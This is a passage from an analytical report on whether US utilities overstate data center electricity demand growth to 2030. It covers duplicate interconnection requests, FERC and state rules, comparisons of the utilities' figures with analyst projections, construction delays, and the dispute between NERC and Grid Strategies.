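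The Texas rule would not reveal a duplicate request in Ohio. Wilson and Meyer also point out that a list of sites is of limited use unless the utility knows which ones are substitutes for each other, since a company that discloses five sites may intend to build on all five. According to RMI, Pennsylvania's Load Forecast Accountability Act goes further by giving the state's utility commission access to contracts between utilities and their customers. It also encourages the commission to work with PJM and other states' regulators to avoid counting the same project in several territories.

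The U.S. House passed the Load Forecasting Enhancement Act on September 15, 2026, and EPSA urged the Senate to act on it. Under an April draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *Load Forecasting Enhancement Act*, 2026), regional joint boards would study forecasting methods, data transparency and the accuracy of past forecasts, and FERC would then recommend improvements. The bill only encourages states to consider the recommendations, as Rep. Menendez's office explained in *Menendez and Balderson Applaud Advancement of Key Grid Reliability Bill*. It would therefore do little about duplicate requests in the near term.

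FERC has more direct power over the regional grid operators, but it had not settled its rules by mid-November 2026. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary told it to begin work on a rule for connecting large loads. FERC's initial response came on June 18, 2026, when it ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their current rules or propose new ones, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) reports that FERC was concerned, among other things, that existing procedures would not deter speculative or duplicate requests. ERCOT is not among the six because its grid is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

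The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC may not accept all the proposals. In October, it rejected most of a separate PJM plan to cut supply to large loads that lacked matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

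### After the contract

A signed contract removes much of the doubt about whether a developer is serious, but the project can still be late. In Grant County, Washington, some large loads may have to wait up to seven years, partly because permits for new lines across federal land are hard to get. Customers can also draw less power than they agreed to. Forecasters told Wilson and Meyer that they had little confidence in the figures data centers supply, even in signed contracts. Dominion, which has more than 11 years of data on data center customers, forecasts that they will use much less than their contracted load through the mid-2030s.

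A minimum bill protects other customers if a data center draws less power than planned, because the owner still pays for part of the capacity it reserved. But it does not correct the forecast, so a utility that builds for the contracted load will still have built too much, although it will recover more of the cost from the data center's owner.

Forecasters also have to decide how long the load will last. Wilson and Meyer found no forecast that allowed for large customers to leave or cut their use after reaching full load. Power plants and lines last for decades, often much longer than the contracts that justify them, so a utility that screens every project strictly can still have unused capacity if data centers later close or need less electricity.

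## How much of the forecast data center load is likely to arrive

Each utility screens its own requests, but none checks whether the combined forecasts imply more data centers than the industry could equip. In the November 2025 report, Wilson and colleagues compared the utilities' combined forecast with estimates from analysts who follow the data center industry, and estimated that the utilities' forecast was 25 GW too high. Some analysts have since raised their estimates a lot, but construction and electricity use suggest that much of the load will arrive late.

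### Where the 25 GW comes from

Wilson and colleagues compared the utilities' forecast of 90 GW of data center growth with a 65 GW estimate from TD Cowen, an investment bank. In May 2024, TD Cowen estimated how much new power data centers would need by 2030 to run the chips that manufacturers expected to ship. A chip forecast avoids counting duplicate requests, because a developer installs each chip only once. Cleanview, a firm that tracks individual projects, listed about 60 GW of data centers due to open before the end of the decade. Wilson and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen publications and found that the other analysts also expected growth well below 90 GW.

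The analysts judged that data centers were unlikely to add much more than 65 GW, about 25 GW less than the 90 GW utilities forecast. Using the lower figure reduces total growth in peak demand from 166 GW to 141 GW. The report describes the utilities' data center forecast as about 40% too high, and journalists have repeated that figure, including St. John in *Data-center power forecasts climb to unreachable heights*. The 40% comes from dividing the 25 GW excess by the analysts' 65 GW. The excess is only 28% of the utilities' 90 GW, so a regulator who cut their forecast by 40% would end up at 54 GW, below the analysts' figure.

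Wilson gave Utility Dive three possible explanations for the gap. Utilities struggle to identify duplicate requests. Customers may not be honest about their plans, or only a few top executives may know them, so the staff who deal with the utility can't give a reliable answer. Schedules may also slip as developers wait for chips and other backlogged equipment, in which case the 90 GW could still arrive, but not until 2032.

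A delay of that length could explain the whole gap. If 90 GW arrived at a steady pace over seven years instead of five, about 64 GW would be in place by 2030, almost exactly TD Cowen's figure. So evidence that data centers are behind schedule doesn't by itself show that the requests were speculative. The difference matters to customers, because paying for a power plant built two years early is much less of a burden than paying for one that nobody needs.

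### Weaknesses in the comparison

TD Cowen's projection was 18 months old when Grid Strategies used it, and chip forecasts change quickly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of the shipment data behind its own estimates. Forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 had fallen by as much as half, while revenue forecasts had risen substantially, because the industry was moving to fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. An estimate based only on the number of chips could therefore be far off.

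Cleanview's total could be too low or too high. Its list may miss some projects, and the Grid Strategies report says in one place that the list covers openings before 2029 and in another before 2030. If the earlier date is correct, the list leaves out two years of the utilities' forecast period. But the total could be too high because it counts each data center at full size from the day it opens, although many will still be adding equipment in 2030. Other analysts use utilities' published data and information from developers, so they may repeat some of the utilities' errors.

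Utilities have also recently forecast too little growth. In 2022 they expected the national summer peak to grow from 804 GW to 822 GW by 2025, an increase of 18 GW. Their 2025 filings put the 2025 peak at 829 GW, an increase of 25 GW. The Grid Strategies report calls this the actual growth, but 829 GW is itself a forecast. The revision is also weak evidence that the 2030 forecasts are too low, because they already include many of the large data center requests, most of which came too late for the 2022 forecast.

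### Newer projections on a common scale

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW of installed capacity in 2030, 52% more than the energy research firm had expected seven months earlier. The forecast rose mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects. Installed capacity reached 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% above BloombergNEF's forecast, according to Utility Dive. In *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Tom Wilson and colleagues at EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, raised their projections for 2030 by about 60% from those they made in 2024.

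BloombergNEF's 118 GW includes data centers that already exist. Subtracting the existing 47 GW leaves 71 GW of growth in capacity, which data centers rarely use in full. The size of the load depends heavily on whether it is measured as average use, peak use or interconnection capacity. Smith and colleagues project that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW. With Dominion's load factor of 82%, the peak would be about 90 GW. The same facilities would need 148 GW of interconnection capacity, because Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half of what they have.

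The table below converts each projection to growth in peak load, using an assumed load factor of 82% for projections of annual use. For BloombergNEF's projection, it uses an assumed ratio of peak load to capacity of 60% to 75%, derived from EPRI's figures for 2024 (35 to 44 GW of capacity and 177 to 192 TWh of use).

| Projection | Method | Published figure for 2030 | Growth in peak load (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
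| Utilities, added up by Wilson and colleagues | Forecasts filed with FERC | 90 GW of growth | 90 |
| TD Cowen | Chip shipments | 65 GW of growth | 65 |
| Smith and colleagues | Chip and server shipments | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | 64 (range 46–91) |
| Blanford and colleagues | Project tracking | 380–790 TWh | 27–84 |
| BloombergNEF | Project tracking | 118 GW of capacity | 43–53 |

The conversions are rough. At a load factor of 70%, the central estimate from Smith and colleagues would be 75 GW instead of 64 GW, and new AI data centers may use more of their capacity than older ones. But the Berkeley Lab and EPRI projections start from 2024, a year earlier than the utilities' forecast, so their growth figures include some load that had already arrived by 2025. Smith and colleagues also leave out cryptocurrency mining, which utilities include.

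Even so, the utilities' 90 GW is near the top of these projections. Smith and colleagues reach their upper bound by giving every uncertain factor its highest value at once, which they consider unlikely. In EPRI's low scenario, developers complete most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, according to *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026). In the high scenario, they complete every project in both groups and 30% of those in early planning. The utilities' total is slightly above the high scenario, so it seems to leave little room for failed projects.

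Other analysts' forecasts are closer to the utilities' or above them. Utility Dive reported that S&P expected data center capacity to exceed 180 GW in 2030, which would mean at least 80 to 100 GW of growth in peak load by the same conversion. Bank of America's analysts thought data centers could add roughly 125 GW over five years. Grid Strategies found that all the other analysts' forecasts were well below 90 GW when it made its comparison, but that is no longer true.

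It is also less clear that chips will be the limiting factor. In July 2025, London Economics International, a consultancy working for an environmental law group, found that US data center projections for 2030 would require 90% of the world's chip supply, which it called "unrealistic," Utility Dive reported. A year later, BloombergNEF modeled how much data center capacity expected AI chip sales would require if nothing else limited construction. The result for 2030 was 42 GW higher than its main forecast. BloombergNEF attributes the gap to energy constraints, so in its view developers will run short of power before chips.

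### Construction and grid connections

Construction is a good guide to load growth over the next two or three years, since few speculative projects reach that stage. GlobeSt (2026) reported that JLL, a real estate firm, counted more than 35 GW of data centers under construction in North America. Tenants had leased nearly 60% of this capacity, and the owners planned to use the rest themselves. If these data centers peak at 60% to 75% of capacity, they would add 21 to 26 GW of peak load, so most of the 90 GW that utilities forecast would have to come from projects that had not broken ground by early 2026.

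Many data center projects are late. Sightline Climate (2026), a data firm, estimated that 30% to 50% of the capacity due to open worldwide in 2026 would not open by the end of the year. Of at least 16 GW due, only about 5 GW was under construction, and a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% had their opening dates changed without publicity.

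But 2026 could still be a record year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, the most so far. If half of the 16 GW due in 2026 opens, that would be 8 GW. SemiAnalysis, a research firm with its own model of the industry, rejects Sightline's figures for the United States and says the total Sightline uses to calculate the delayed share is "off by multiples." However, SemiAnalysis has also flagged many delayed sites, including one that has slipped to 2029 because it lacks a gas pipeline.

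Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only 50% to 60% of the data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. It still forecasts that US data center demand will rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, an average increase of more than 17 GW a year.

The utilities' forecast requires the grid to connect 18 GW of new data center demand a year, but BloombergNEF estimates that it has never connected more than 10 GW in one year. At 10 GW a year, data centers would add 50 GW over five years. Developers can avoid the wait by building gas plants on site, and BloombergNEF thinks they will have to build 48 GW of them by 2035 if the grid doesn't connect data centers any faster. Wilson and colleagues cite figures from Wood Mackenzie, another research firm, in which only 9% of planned data centers include on-site generation,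 but those projects account for a third of the planned capacity. A data center with its own power plant can open on time and still add little to the peak load that the utility has to serve.

Many developers are inexperienced, which is another reason to expect delays. BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest US projects, totaling 87 GW, belong to companies that have never built a data center. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon take 5.3 years to plan and build one, compared with 8.4 years for other developers. At that slower pace, a smaller company that started planning in 2025 would finish in 2033.

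### Electricity demand so far

Many utilities reported roughly flat electricity deliveries for the third quarter of 2025. Wilson told Utility Dive late that year that 2026 would probably show whether the new load was arriving, and the results so far are mixed.

*Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reported a new peak in August. By early September, ERCOT's weekly average peaks had been above a 2023 record for six weeks, according to Utility Dive. Texas demand is growing, but the old record had stood for three years, and ERCOT's forecast requires growth of 10.1% a year through 2030. Ascend Analytics expects a shortage of power plants to slow the growth. It found that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection will not have matching generation by 2030.

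PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026), published in January, forecasts lower peaks through 2032 than the previous edition did. The American Public Power Association attributed the reduction to closer vetting of data center requests and to new forecasts for the economy and electric vehicles. Two months before the report was published, Wilson and colleagues had expected PJM to raise its forecast in the next revision.

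The Energy Information Administration forecasts that national electricity use will grow 2% in both 2026 and 2027, which is also low compared with the growth of more than 5% a year through 2030 implied by the utilities' filings. If the agency is right, use would have to grow by more than 7% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the level the utilities forecast. Electricity use last grew that fast in the 1960s. Some very large projects could speed up growth before 2028. Wilson and colleagues counted 16 data centers of at least 1 GW each, totaling nearly 30 GW of demand, due to open in 2026 and 2027. Only about half had begun construction by the time of the report.

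### Utilities' incentives and the dispute with NERC

A regulated utility earns a return on the plants and lines it builds, so a high forecast can justify a larger and more profitable construction program. Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) write in *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that many utilities therefore have an incentive to overstate load growth. St. John reports that opponents of new gas plants in Georgia fear that customers will pay for them through higher bills. Dominion has responded to similar criticism in Virginia by saying that it needs new gas plants to keep the grid reliable as data centers grow.

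AEP has both a financial interest in growth and good evidence for it. S&P Global (2025) reported that the company planned to raise its five-year capital spending by $16 billion, to $70 billion, partly to serve data centers. But AEP bases its forecast on financial commitments from customers, including 18 GW from data centers by 2030. Utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their territory, so AEP can't turn away a customer with a signed contract just because analysts expect less growth nationally.

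The size of the excess became part of a public dispute in early 2026. In January NERC, the grid reliability body, found that 13 of 23 areas in North America faced an elevated or high risk of power shortages over the next five years (Power Magazine, 2026). NERC used the utilities' figures, which put demand growth by 2030 at 160 GW, including 90 GW from data centers. According to Utility Dive, Trump administration officials have cited the assessment in seeking to keep old power plants open.

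Brooks and colleagues at Grid Strategies called NERC's assessment "too pessimistic" in a review for four environmental groups. One of their objections is that NERC applied a stricter test to supply than to demand. It counted new power plants only if they had signed an interconnection agreement, but counted large loads whose commitments were firm enough for planning studies. NERC also assumed that large customers in Texas would cut their electricity use in emergencies, which offset 84% of the state's peak growth through 2035, but made no similar assumption for other regions.

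The criticism of NERC's test is fair, but Grid Strategies' alternative cuts the forecast by much more than the firm's earlier estimate did. Brooks and colleagues reduce data center growth by two-thirds, to about 30 GW. Half of the reduction comes from the chip comparison, in which they round the excess up from 28% to a third and still rely on TD Cowen's 2024 projection. For the other half, they assume that many data centers will use their own generators or batteries at peak times, which few are yet required to do. The review also counts plants still waiting for approval, and new transmission lines that it describes as unlikely by 2030, to show that every region would have enough power.

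NERC replied that it had used "published criteria" and considered several kinds of studies and risk scenarios, but its reply did not address the possible double counting of data centers. A week later, its chief executive, James Robb, told a House subcommittee that demand was growing faster than supply (*Testimony of James B. Robb*, 2026). NERC has good reason to plan for high demand, since its job is to warn of shortages, but state regulators also have to consider the cost to customers if the load doesn't come.
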